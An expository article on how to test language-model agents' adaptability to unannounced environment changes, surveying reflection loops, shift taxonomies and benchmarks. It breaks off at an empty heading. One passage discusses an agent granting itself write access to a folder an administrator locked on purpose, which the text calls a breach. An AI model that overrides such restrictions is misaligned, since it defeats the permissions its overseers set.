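# Adaptability under distributional shift as a test of reflective agents

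## Agents that revise their decisions, and environments that change

Adaptability under distributional shift is an artificial agent's capacity to restore or protect its performance by changing its behaviour after its environment changes. Researchers test it by altering the environment, often without telling the agent, and recording how the agent responds. For example, an AI agent that writes weekly reports might always save them in one folder, until an administrator makes that folder read-only and the agent's usual save command returns an error. The agent might repeat the command twenty times, or it might save the report in a neighbouring folder. It might instead review its earlier decisions, conclude that it had assumed last week's location would still work, and from then on check for write permission before choosing a location. A test that checks only whether this week's report exists cannot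 distinguish the last two responses.

### The parts of the interaction

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by its actions. A language-model agent combines a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, with a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

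The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. At each step the environment is in a state *s*, here the arrangement of files in folders. The agent receives an observation *o*, which usually covers only part of the state, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*, a number that scores the step, such as 1 for a saved report and 0 for anything else. The agent's policy, written π(a | o, m), gives the probability of each action given the observation and the contents of the agent's memory *m*. The record of one run is a trajectory τ = (o₁, z₁, a₁, o₂, z₂, a₂, …), where *z* is the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

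### What shifts, and why agents are not classifiers

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write a single step of interaction as one joint probability:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors give the probability of being in a state, making a particular observation there, taking a particular action in response, moving to a particular next state, and getting a particular reward. A distributional shift has occurred when this joint distribution differs before and after some point for the same policy parameters. For that to happen, at least one of the mechanisms behind the factors must have changed. In the folder example, p(s′ | s, a) has changed because the old save command no longer leads to a state with a new file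 in it.

Under this definition, a distributional shift is a change in how the environment generates data. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The agent's observations differ from step to step, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. If the obstacles start to move randomly, or two cells at a time, there is a shift. There is no shift when an agent visits new states only because it has updated its policy, since the environment has not changed. Much of the older literature uses the term more loosely, for any mismatch between an agent's training data and the data it later encounters. In what follows, distributional shift means a difference between the conditions an agent now faces and those it was trained on or has met so far, where "conditions" refers to how the environment generates data.

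Shift is simpler for a classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs. The pairs of inputs and correct labels follow a different distribution in use than in training. The label the program gives one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

An agent's actions can affect which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how this can multiply mistakes in imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's choices. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If its mistakes did not affect later situations, it would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. But a mistake can carry the program into a situation the expert never met, which its training did not cover, and there the next mistake is more likely. In the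 worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that means as many as 25 mistakes rather than half a mistake. The number grows linearly with T instead if the program keeps its error rate low in the situations that its own actions produce, and if an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

Nothing in the environment had changed in that example, so when an agent's performance drops after a shift, part of the drop may come from the shift and part from the agent's own drift afterwards. A no-shift control, which is a matched run in which the environment stays the same, helps to separate the two. Agents with different habits also gather different evidence about the same shift; for example, an agent that happens to save nothing that week never finds out about the folder.

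### Reflection with fixed weights

A language model's weights, the numbers that training has set, usually stay fixed while an agent is at work. The text that the model reads can change, and the standard reflection loop works through that text. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave the loop an early form with three roles:

1. An Actor, the language model that takes the actions, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
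2. An Evaluator scores the trajectory. It can be another language model, a hand-written rule or a set of tests.
3. A Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The lesson goes into memory, the environment resets, and the Actor tries again with the lesson in front of it.

The loop ends when the Evaluator passes the attempt. Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three lessons, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. They treat the policy as the model's parameters together with the memory, so a new lesson changes the policy even though the weights stay the same. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) expresses this as π_effective(a | s) = π_θ(a | s, m, L), where θ is the fixed weights and L is a lesson drawn from a failed trajectory. The agent retrieves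 L when it encounters a similar task.

Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a set of text-only environments in which an agent must, for example, find a spatula in a drawer. The agent reflected whenever it repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A version that restarted without reflecting stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds.

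This result is about retrying, though, and is little evidence about shift. Each new attempt began in the same environment, so a lesson that was true in the first round was still true in the twelfth. If the environment can change, an agent may keep a lesson such as "save reports in the shared folder" after it has stopped being good advice. The loop is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one that remembers at most three lessons and drops the oldest first, so it can discard a true lesson and keep a false one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that self-reflection itself can become unstable and oscillate, like any adaptive system whose target moves as the system optimises it. It advises builders to get the underlying agent working predictably before adding self-reflection.

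Whether this counts as reflection depends on how the word is defined. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a single crisp definition is possible, but they distinguish reflection from deliberation, which is thinking out a decision, and from a plain feedback loop in which the system never examines itself. Their model is the educational theorist David Kolb's learning cycle, in which a person has an experience, evaluates it in context, forms an abstract concept from it and sets out to test the concept. The *Reflexion* loop has rough counterparts to all four steps. Its counterpart to the abstract concept is probably the weakest, since a lesson can be as thin as "try the other folder".

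For testing, a more modest definition is enough: a reflective agent assesses its own past decisions and uses the assessment in later ones. An experiment in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) shows why the second condition matters. Simulated agents spent 300 steps settling into a favoured state, and the experimenters then reversed the payoff of that state. In one group, reflection edited the agents' dispositions, while control agents received the same signal but never applied it. All 150 agents in the first group abandoned the state and settled on another, after a median of 152 steps, and the share of time they spent in the old state fell from 94% to 6%. Among the controls, it fell from 40% to 25%. The contrast is partly a result of the design, since the controls had no means of revising anything and had a weaker preference for the state to begin with. Still, the experiment shows why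 fluent self-criticism is not evidence that an agent is reflective if the criticism has no effect on what the agent does later.

### Action, strategy and rule

An agent can use its assessment to revise its next action *a*, its strategy σ, or the rule *g* by which it picks strategies. If it has failed to save a report in a read-only folder, it can revise *a* by changing the file name and trying the folder again. It can revise σ, which turns observations into actions, by saving somewhere else or sending the report by e-mail. It can also revise *g*, which picks a strategy based on the history so far, from "use whatever worked last time" to "check first, then choose". A revision of *g* should help in situations the agent has not met yet, such as a full disk or an expired password, whereas a new σ may only solve the problem with the folder.

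In *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), an agent fails the test of adaptive interaction if it retries the same call after an error, and passes if it detects the type of error and switches strategy. The paper treats the switch as a sign that the agent is simulating consequences before it acts. That seems generous, since a script with a programmed fallback for every common error would also pass. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents prepare training data for other models and may revise any earlier choice after each round. It has a stricter standard for a useful revision, which must follow from a diagnosis of the last result rather than a hope that another attempt will go better.

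*AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives a worked example of revising the rule. After each research campaign, the leading agent enters a separate review session in which it runs no new experiments. It reads the records and proposes edits to the harnesses and skills for later campaigns. It should note where each edit applies and any evidence against it, and it may propose nothing if the records don't justify a change.

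Adaptation can also be sorted by mechanism. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish contextual adaptation, in which a system behaves differently because its context differs, from parametric adaptation, which updates the function that links states to actions. They place reflective adaptation above both. There, the system reasons about how to update that function and may drop a strategy or a model of the world altogether. In their scheme, a thermostat does not adapt, language models adapt contextually, a robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp after failures adapts parametrically, and only humans adapt reflectively.

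The scheme fits a bare language model better than a modern agent. A *Reflexion* agent's weights never change, so its adaptation is contextual when classified by mechanism. But the lesson in its memory might be "check for write permission before choosing a folder", which replaces a rule. How deep a change goes is separate from how it is stored, and a test of adaptability mostly needs to measure depth.

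Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work without experiments, comes closer to depth. He calls the whole mapping from what an agent holds to what it does its selector, Π. An agent is reflective in a weak sense if its behaviour responds to its own condition, such as low confidence or a recent failure. It is reflective in a stronger sense if it revises Π itself when self-monitoring or criticism shows that its way of choosing needs to change. It is adaptive only if its selector comes to choose differently for the same inputs, in response to outcomes or corrections, and the change proves to be an improvement over the episodes that follow; undirected change is called drift. If the reporting agent concludes from one error message that it should never save anything to disk again, it has revised its selector but is worse off. A single rescued report cannot show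 that a revision was adaptive, because that depends on how the agent performs in later weeks.

For language-model agents, it matters whether memory counts as part of the policy. Dias Ferreira lists memory among the inputs to the selector Π, so on a strict reading a new lesson changes the selector's input but not the selector itself. Shinn and colleagues count memory as part of the policy. Their convention is more useful for testing, because an observer of the agent's decisions sees the same change in behaviour wherever the agent has stored it. On that convention, "the rule behind a decision" covers the weights, memory and harness instructions together.

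### Self-revising decision trajectories

"Self-revising decision trajectory" has no settled definition in the literature. Here it means a trajectory in which the agent's assessment of its earlier decisions changes the strategy or rule behind its later ones (σ or *g* in the notation above). A new file name does not qualify. A scripted fallback does not qualify either, because no assessment came before it. The earlier decisions may belong to a previous run, as in *Reflexion*, where a lesson takes effect only at the next attempt. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* counts only revision within a single session.

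The causal part of that definition is hard to verify. A record can show that an agent wrote a reflection and then behaved differently, but the error message alone might have caused the change. Establishing the cause requires an experiment, such as rerunning the agent without the reflection step.

Some related papers use "revision" in a different sense. In *SE-Agent* (2025), the agent edits its trajectories by reviewing several complete attempts at a problem, removing circular reasoning and combining good segments from different attempts. This produces a better attempt, but the agent may choose exactly as before the next time. *Revisable by Design* (2026) deals with a user who changes the request halfway through a run. The agent must then decide how far to roll back, which effects to undo and how to continue. A new instruction prompts this revision, so the agent need not find fault with its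 earlier decisions.

A benchmark category is a group of benchmarks meant to measure one property. Dias Ferreira sorts current agent benchmarks by what they track, such as software work (SWE-bench Pro), computer use (OSWorld 2.0), and coherence over thousands of steps (Vending-Bench). None of his groups covers recovery from a changed environment. Such a category could include tests in settings as different as a maze and an office, provided that each test changes the environment and scores how the agent responds. It is less clear that these tests would all measure the same property. In the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of learning methods varied with which part of the interaction had changed, and no method was best in every case.

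## What counts as a change of environment

The designer of an adaptability test has to decide what to change, when to change it and how much to tell the agent. For the agent that files weekly reports, the designer could make the folder read-only, remove the save command or have another program rename the reports. These changes test different things, and some changes test nothing because the agent never encounters them.

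### What a designer can alter

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes a hypothetical underwater vehicle that leaves familiar coastal waters for a region with distorted sonar, strong currents and aggressive predators. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) uses variants of chess to illustrate kinds of change. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) alters the rules of poker and the payoffs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The table sorts some of these examples by what changes.

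| What changes | For the reporting agent | In the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The list of folders arrives in a new format | Sonar reflections become distorted (Langley) |
| Available actions | The save command disappears | An agent gains the ability to jump (Langley) |
| Permissions | The folder becomes read-only | The rules restrict poker players' bets at a critical stage (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li) |
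| Dynamics | Saved files vanish after an hour | All chess pieces move forward one square every three turns (Holder and colleagues) |
| Rewards | Only reports of one page now count | Betrayal pays more or less than it did (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li) |
| Other agents | A colleague's program starts renaming the reports | A chess opponent adopts a new opening (Holder and colleagues) |

In the notation for a single step of interaction, a change in observations alters p(o | s) and a change in rewards alters p(r | s, a, s′). The other four rows all alter p(s′ | s, a), because the same action now leads to a different next state. These four changes still call for different responses. An agent cannot use a command that no longer exists, but it may be able to give itself write access to a locked folder. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) accepts this as a successful adaptation.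 Restoring access is reasonable if the folder became read-only by accident, but it is a breach if an administrator locked the folder on purpose. A test that changes permissions should therefore make clear whether the restriction is accidental or deliberate.

A language-model agent's observations and actions are hard to change separately. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers cases where developers rename a tool's parameters or reword its description without changing what the tool does. The agent reads these names as text and writes them back when it calls the tool, so a new name changes both what it sees and what it must do. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) also vary what users ask for and the domain of the task. All the agents they trained, whether on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, lost performance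 under such shifts, though to different degrees.

### When the change comes, and with what warning

If the folder is read-only from the start of a run, only the agent's training and stored lessons can mislead it. If the folder turns read-only after four successful saves, those saves can also mislead the agent, because they are recent evidence that its method works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) uses this second type of change, switching which tools are reliable partway through a session without telling the agent. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid puzzle whose dynamics can change mid-run, but it also hides some rules and adds noise to the observations. This is closer to real use, but it makes failures harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed the change or may never have worked out the original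 rule.

Some unannounced changes are harder for an agent to detect than others. When a developer rewords a tool's description, the agent isn't notified but can read the new wording. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harder test, ToolQA-D, in which the names, signatures and behaviour of software interfaces drift without the agent's knowledge. In the most extreme case, the agent's only clue is that an answer that used to be right is now wrong.

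Langley restricts his research problem to sudden changes that then stay fairly stable, so that what the agent learns about them remains useful for a while. With a gradual change, such as a save command that takes slightly longer every week until it times out, the agent has little reason to suspect anything in any single week. But a hazard that spreads across a grid at a fixed rate is not a shift, and neither are Wibowo and colleagues' moving obstacles.

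The designer can also bring back earlier conditions, for instance by unlocking the folder again. An agent can then reuse its old method unless it has overwritten it, in which case it has to find the method again. Changes can also be local or global. Langley hypothesises that global changes, such as thicker water everywhere, hurt performance more than local ones but allow faster recovery, because they affect so many actions that the agent quickly gathers evidence about them.

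### Relative to an agent and its strategy

By Wibowo and colleagues' definition, a shift requires a changed mechanism, and the agent's policy must also lead it to encounter that change. Suppose the company's mail server starts rejecting attachments, but the reporting agent never sends e-mail. In their equation, p(s′ | s, a) has changed for the action "send by e-mail", but the agent's probability of taking that action, p(a | s, o), is zero, so the product is zero both before and after the change. The joint distribution over what this agent sees, does and gets stays the same, so no shift has occurred. For an agent that does e-mail its reports, the same server change is a shift.

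An agent's history matters as well. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, count a state of the world *w̌* as novel for an agent if

min over *w* in *E* of D(*w*, *w̌*) > δ

Here *E* contains every state the agent has experienced so far, whether or not the agent remembers it. D measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and δ is a threshold. Even the most similar state in *E* must differ from *w̌* by more than δ. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, go further and define novelty by what the agent knows or can infer. Their example is a mass spectrometer, which is new to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it.

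The answer also depends on what counts as part of the agent. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* adds a small repair layer that corrects a model's tool calls after the interface has changed. On 200 tasks from a standard test of tool calling, the layer raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 58.0% to 80.5%. If the layer counts as part of the agent's harness, the agent handled much of the change even though the model was not retrained.

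Kejriwal, Thomas and Li show directly that the effect of a change depends on the strategy. They held 30 prisoner's dilemma strategies fixed, played them against each other, and repeated the tournament under each of 20 altered payoff schemes. The strategies differed widely in how well they maintained their performance. They also ranked the changes by how much they disturbed results across all the strategies, but a different set of 30 might produce a different ranking.

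In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues (2024) set the goal of coping with "structurally unexpected" changes. Whether a change is unexpected depends on what the system expects. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that, like an immune system, it gets better at handling adverse events by experiencing them. The same change would therefore be a milder test of such a system each time it recurred.

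*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, without reference to any agent or point in time. A program can then generate endless changes without knowing which agents will face them. A test designer probably needs both this agent-free view and one that refers to agents. An agent-free description lets others reproduce the change, but only a check against particular strategies can establish whether the change tests anything.

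### Three hard cases

Boult and colleagues apply their definitions to CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity or the strength of its push.

Under the definition used here, a change that leaves the agent's observations the same is not a shift. For example, the designer might add a second cart that the agent cannot see and that has no effect on the first. Agents could score highly on a benchmark full of such changes without adapting. However, a change that the agent does not encounter under its current strategy may make a better strategy available. In a Minecraft-like world that Goel and colleagues describe, the agent has to craft a pogo stick, and a new supplier may be able to help it do so more efficiently. An agent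 that never deals with the supplier succeeds as often as before but misses this gain in efficiency. The loss would appear in its regret relative to a policy that used the supplier, but not in its success rate.

Some changes have a trivial workaround. Suppose the save command fails, but the error message gives the path of the new folder and the agent copies it. The agent has adapted to a shift, but a short script could have done the same. In CartPole, some changes need no workaround. Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that an agent that planned with the wrong value for gravity or pole length balanced the pole as well as before. A steady sideways force hurt the same agent because it changed which push was correct. The size of a physical change is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to adapt to, and a designer should first ask whether it changes which action is right.

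Some changes make the task impossible. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. This is still a shift, but no adaptation can restore performance. Boult and colleagues calculate regret as the agent's loss minus the loss from the best available action. Both losses are 0 when a change is harmless and 1 when the pole can't be saved, so regret is 0 in either case. A designer therefore needs success rates as well as regret to tell the two cases apart. An impossible task can still test whether an agent notices and reports that it can't succeed, which is a different ability from recovery.

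Singh and colleagues try to screen out all three cases when they build changed tasks. They keep a change only if the old solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.

### Card sorting and reversal learning

Psychologists have long used unannounced rule changes in their tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards that vary in the colour, shape and number of their figures. The examiner says only whether each match is right, not which feature counts. After a set number of cards the rule changes without warning, and the person has to infer the new one. In probabilistic reversal learning, a person chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often, and at some point the two options swap reward probabilities.

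Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Bench*, adapted both tests for language models, along with five others. Three of the seven include unannounced changes: card sorting, reversal learning, and a "meta-bandit" task in which the rewarded option switches at regular intervals. The other four involve predicting the weather from cues, noticing an out-of-place sentence, recalling an earlier letter, and gambling with a chance to reconsider. The researchers tested 16 models without tools or added memory. Most date from 2024, including o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are no guide to current systems.

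The card test had 72 trials in six blocks of 12. Averaged across models, accuracy was as follows.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Shape | Colour | Number | Shape | Colour | Number |
| Accuracy | 80% | 44% | 26% | 76% | 47% | 45% |

By the third block, the average was about what guessing among four cards would give. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to models that kept sorting by shape after the rule changed. The experiment had no control without a rule change, but the recovery in the fourth block makes it unlikely that the length of the session caused the drop. Shape was the first rule in every session, so the models may have kept applying the first rule they learned, or they may have been biased toward shape from the start. Varying the order of the rules would have separated these two explanations.

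In the reversal task, the better option paid out 80% of the time until the probabilities swapped after trial 20. The five models that scored below 50 points out of 100 largely stayed with their old choice. Most of the others repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss. This strategy works well enough for a single reversal but does poorly in the meta-bandit task, where the rewarded option switched every two trials. An agent that always reacts to the last result gets the first trial of each new block wrong and the second right, so it earns about half the available reward. An agent that spotted the pattern could earn nearly all of it, but no model did.

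The meta-bandit task also shows that whether an environment counts as changing can depend on the agent's model of it. The environment seems to keep changing until the agent finds the single fixed rule behind it, after which the agent has nothing left to adapt to.

### Held-out levels and DARPA's concealed changes

A reinforcement learning agent tested on the same game levels it trained on may score well only because it has memorised them. CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI, and Procgen, a later suite of 16 games, use programs to generate levels, so researchers can train an agent on a limited set and score it on levels it has not seen. The new levels mainly change which states the agent encounters, p(s), and the rules of the game stay the same. Nothing changes during a run, and an agent with general enough skills can pass without altering its policy, so held-out levels test robustness more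 than adaptation.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023 to develop agents that could cope with changes their builders had not foreseen. According to Holder and colleagues, earlier researchers had often designed both the agent and the changes that tested it, so they could hardly have failed to anticipate the changes. In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents, six teams built tests, and a firewall between them kept the changes secret. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, CartPole and image recognition.

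The programme settled on eight types of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environment, goals and events. In chess, for example, swapping the starting squares of rooks and bishops is a change in relations, and returning captured pieces to the board after a delay is a change in events. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one. Trials began under ordinary conditions, and the change came at a point unknown to the agent. For comparison, a baseline agent with no mechanism for handling novelty went through the same trial. Some agents coped without adapting because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed, which fits the view that a change tests a strategy only if the strategy relies on what changed.

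### Why shift benchmarks wear out

A published test can stop containing a shift even if nobody edits it, because a shift depends on what the agent has already encountered. Once the test's tasks and solutions are on the web, later models may train on them. If the test locks a folder, for example, a model that has memorised where the reports go afterwards is working in familiar conditions.

Adjustable settings protect against the simplest form of this. Li and colleagues can change the payout probabilities or the length of the card test, so a memorised answer is of little use. As evidence, they tested Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained further on data from human psychology experiments, and found that it did no better than the original model. This is suggestive at best, since a model that learns to choose as people do may also pick up their mistakes. The type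 of change also stays the same under new settings, so a model that recognises the Wisconsin test from textbooks can expect the rule to change, even if it does not know when.

Developers may also deliberately train models to handle change. When Singh and colleagues trained models on altered tasks, the models improved on other, unseen altered tasks. The models may have become better at adapting in general, or they may have become familiar with the types of change that one generator produces. It is hard to tell which from a test built with the same generator.

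SAIL-ON protected its tests by keeping them secret. Goel and colleagues, one of the programme's teams, had a separate group evaluate their agent on changes that the agent's developers had not seen. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify. A hidden test can also become less secret with use, because running it on a commercial model sends the tasks to the company's servers.

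Generating fresh changes avoids the need to guard a fixed set. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* describes ProEvolve, a framework that represents an environment's data and tools as a graph. A program can transform this graph to make new versions of the environment with little effort. But Boult and colleagues argue that any enumerable list of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. An agent that trains on enough of a generator's output may eventually stop finding new kinds of change in it.

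Fresh changes also make scores harder to compare. If one agent solves 60% of last year's changed tasks and its successor solves 50% of this year's, the successor may be worse or the new changes may be harder. SAIL-ON's organisers found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and difficulty depends heavily on the agent. Testers can compare both agents on the new version as long as the older one is still available. Even then, the task may be a shift only for the older agent, if its successor is already familiar with the change.

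## Robustness, adaptation and revision told apart

Suppose the reporting agent has two interchangeable tools for saving a file, A and B. For weeks A has worked and B has failed. One morning, without notice, A stops working and B starts. The agent has 25 more reports to save and makes one attempt at each. Four differently built agents might respond like this:

- The double caller runs both A and B for every report, as it always has.
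- The switcher follows a rule that its programmer wrote: use the tool that worked last time, and change tools after a failure.
- The habitual agent has no written rule, but its training included many tasks in which a tool broke, and it learned to try a neighbouring tool after an error.
- The diagnoser reads the error, concludes that A is broken, removes A from its plan and uses B from then on.

The double caller saves all 25 reports. The other three save 24, losing only the report on which they discover the fault. All four have almost the same completion rate, although they achieve it in very different ways.

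Robustness is performance that holds up after a change, whether or not the agent behaves differently. All four agents are robust. Adaptation is protecting performance by changing behaviour, which every agent except the double caller did. Revision is adaptation that replaces an assumption, strategy or decision rule the agent was using. The diagnoser revised because it gave up the assumption that A works. The switcher did not revise, because it now uses a different tool but still chooses tools the same way. The habitual agent is harder to classify because nobody can simply read its rule from its weights.

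Software engineers faced the same difficulty before language-model agents existed. A common definition calls a program self-adaptive if it changes its behaviour when its circumstances change. In *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation*, Bruni, Corradini and colleagues (2012) object that almost any program of reasonable size would qualify, because programs routinely do different things under different conditions. They instead define adaptation as a change to a program's control data while it runs, where control data is the data that someone has singled out as governing the program's behaviour. Their example is a robot that pushes an object unless a sensor reports that it is too heavy, and then asks for help. This counts as adaptation only if the sensor reading is part of the control data. Similarly, whether the switcher adapts depends on whether its record of which tool worked last is part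 of its control data.

Bruni and colleagues also describe towers of adaptation, in which one component changes a program's plan and another, one level up, changes how the first one plans. The switcher has only the lower level, while an agent that revises its rule for picking strategies makes a change at the upper level.

A tester can start by recording what an agent does after a failure as well as whether it finishes the task. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a broken-tool task that sorts responses into five classes: switching to the designated substitute, using another tool for a different action, retrying the same tool, declining to act, and anything else. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3VL-235B chose the substitute more than 77% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45% of the time; GPT-4o tended to use other tools, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to retry. The task separates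 agents that replace a broken tool from agents that keep retrying it, but it would put the switcher, the habitual agent and the diagnoser in the same "substitute" class.

### Random failures and the switching rule

Real tools also fail for temporary reasons, such as a brief network fault. Suppose that after the change, A always fails and B fails at random on 20% of turns. The switcher now abandons B every time B fails.

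Let *x* be the share of turns that the switcher spends on B in the long run. It leaves B on the turns when B fails, which make up 0.2*x* of all turns. It returns to B after every turn on A, because A always fails, and those turns make up 1 − *x*. Over a long run it must leave B as often as it returns, so

0.2*x* = 1 − *x*, which gives *x* = 1/1.2 = 5/6.

The switcher succeeds only on B, where it succeeds 80% of the time. Each visit to B lasts five turns on average, with four successes and one failure, and the switcher then wastes one turn on A. It therefore succeeds on four of every six turns, or about 67%, while an agent that stays with B succeeds on 80%.

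Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed this rule for a gambler who tosses one of two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. If the coins land heads with probabilities α and β, the gambler who stays after heads and switches after tails will in the long run see heads at a rate of

(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β).

With α = 0.8 and β = 0, this is 0.8/1.2, the same 2/3. Robbins also worked out the worst case, in which one coin never lands heads and the other lands heads about 58.6% of the time. In that case the rule costs the gambler about 17 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin. If the better tool never fails, the rule does as well as always using that tool, apart from about one failed call at each change, so a test with perfectly reliable tools won't reveal the rule's weakness.

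Adding random failures exposes a crude switching rule, but it doesn't isolate the diagnoser. A switcher that moves only after two failures in a row still follows a fixed rule, yet it would stay with B for 30 turns on average and then spend two on A. It would succeed on 75% of turns and lose just one more report than the crude switcher when a tool really broke. The double caller would succeed on 80% of turns, the same as an agent that stays put, but it would make twice as many calls, so counting calls would expose it.

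*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested random failures and real changes in the same environment. Agents had to learn what 28 tools with meaningless names did by trying them. In one condition, some tools swapped names between tasks. In another, valid calls sometimes returned a timeout. The table shows how often agents completed all five tasks in an episode, averaged across 15 models.

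| Condition | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool names, no changes | 93% |
| Meaningless names, no changes | 32% |
| Meaningless names, random timeouts | 26% |
| Meaningless names, some names swapped between tasks | 23% |
| Timeouts, swaps and time limits together | 3% |

Meaningless names alone, before anything changes, account for 61 of the 90 points lost in the drop from 93% to 3%. Against the resulting 32% baseline, timeouts lower the average by six points and swaps by nine. Results vary widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with only timeouts or only swaps, but none with everything combined, where it solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. The combined condition includes time limits, so it doesn't measure how well agents cope with noise and change alone. The random failures were fairly easy to recognise because they came with a timeout message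 and did not use up the agent's budget of actions.

### Habits that look like inference

The habitual agent and the diagnoser can behave identically, and neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem with people and animals. In the two-step task, a subject picks one of two actions. Each action usually leads to a different place, and the chance of a reward differs between the places and drifts over time. Occasionally, an action leads instead to the other action's usual place. If a subject that plans is rewarded there, it switches to the other action, because that one is more likely to lead back to the same place.

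Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents on a simplified version of this task. One agent did no planning and learned a fixed response to each combination of place and outcome, such as "after a reward in the left place, choose the left action". The standard analyses would have classed it as a planner. A language model could learn a similar habit in training, such as "after a permission error, try the neighbouring tool", and look just as thoughtful.

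The remedy in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* is to occasionally reverse which action usually leads to which place. After a reversal, the place where the last reward turned up no longer predicts the right action, so the habit fails, but a subject that tracks where each action leads can still plan. A tester of tool-using agents could similarly swap the servers that two commands reach, timing the swaps independently of which server is working.

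A test needs some randomness to distinguish strategies, but too much removes the better strategy's advantage. In the original two-step task, Akam and colleagues found that a planning agent earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. In their simplified task, where good and bad choices differed more clearly, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

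Another approach tests whether an agent applies one piece of evidence to cases it has not yet met under the new conditions. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used four nonsense words, each with the correct answer "left" or "right". All four correct answers reversed together at unannounced moments. An agent that relearns word by word makes an error on each word, while one that infers a general reversal makes a single error, on "baf" for example, and then answers "teq" correctly the first time it sees it after the switch. The plain switching rule fails this test because giving the opposite answer to a different word is right only by chance.

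Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial right after the initial error was significantly better than chance. In those sessions, accuracy on that trial was above 90% for people and about 80% for open-weight language models. This high accuracy is weak evidence of inference, because they selected the sessions for it. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were more common for people than for models, and for larger open-weight models than for smaller ones. But an agent following the fixed rule "after an error, reverse every answer" would also pass. The test shows that an agent treats the four words as linked, but not whether it worked out the link or already had a rule for it.

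An agent may also mix strategies. *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning* found that rodents switched in several ways, some close to the switcher's rule and others that fit gradual learning or inference, so classifying stretches of behaviour is safer than classifying whole agents.

### How the set-shifting test works

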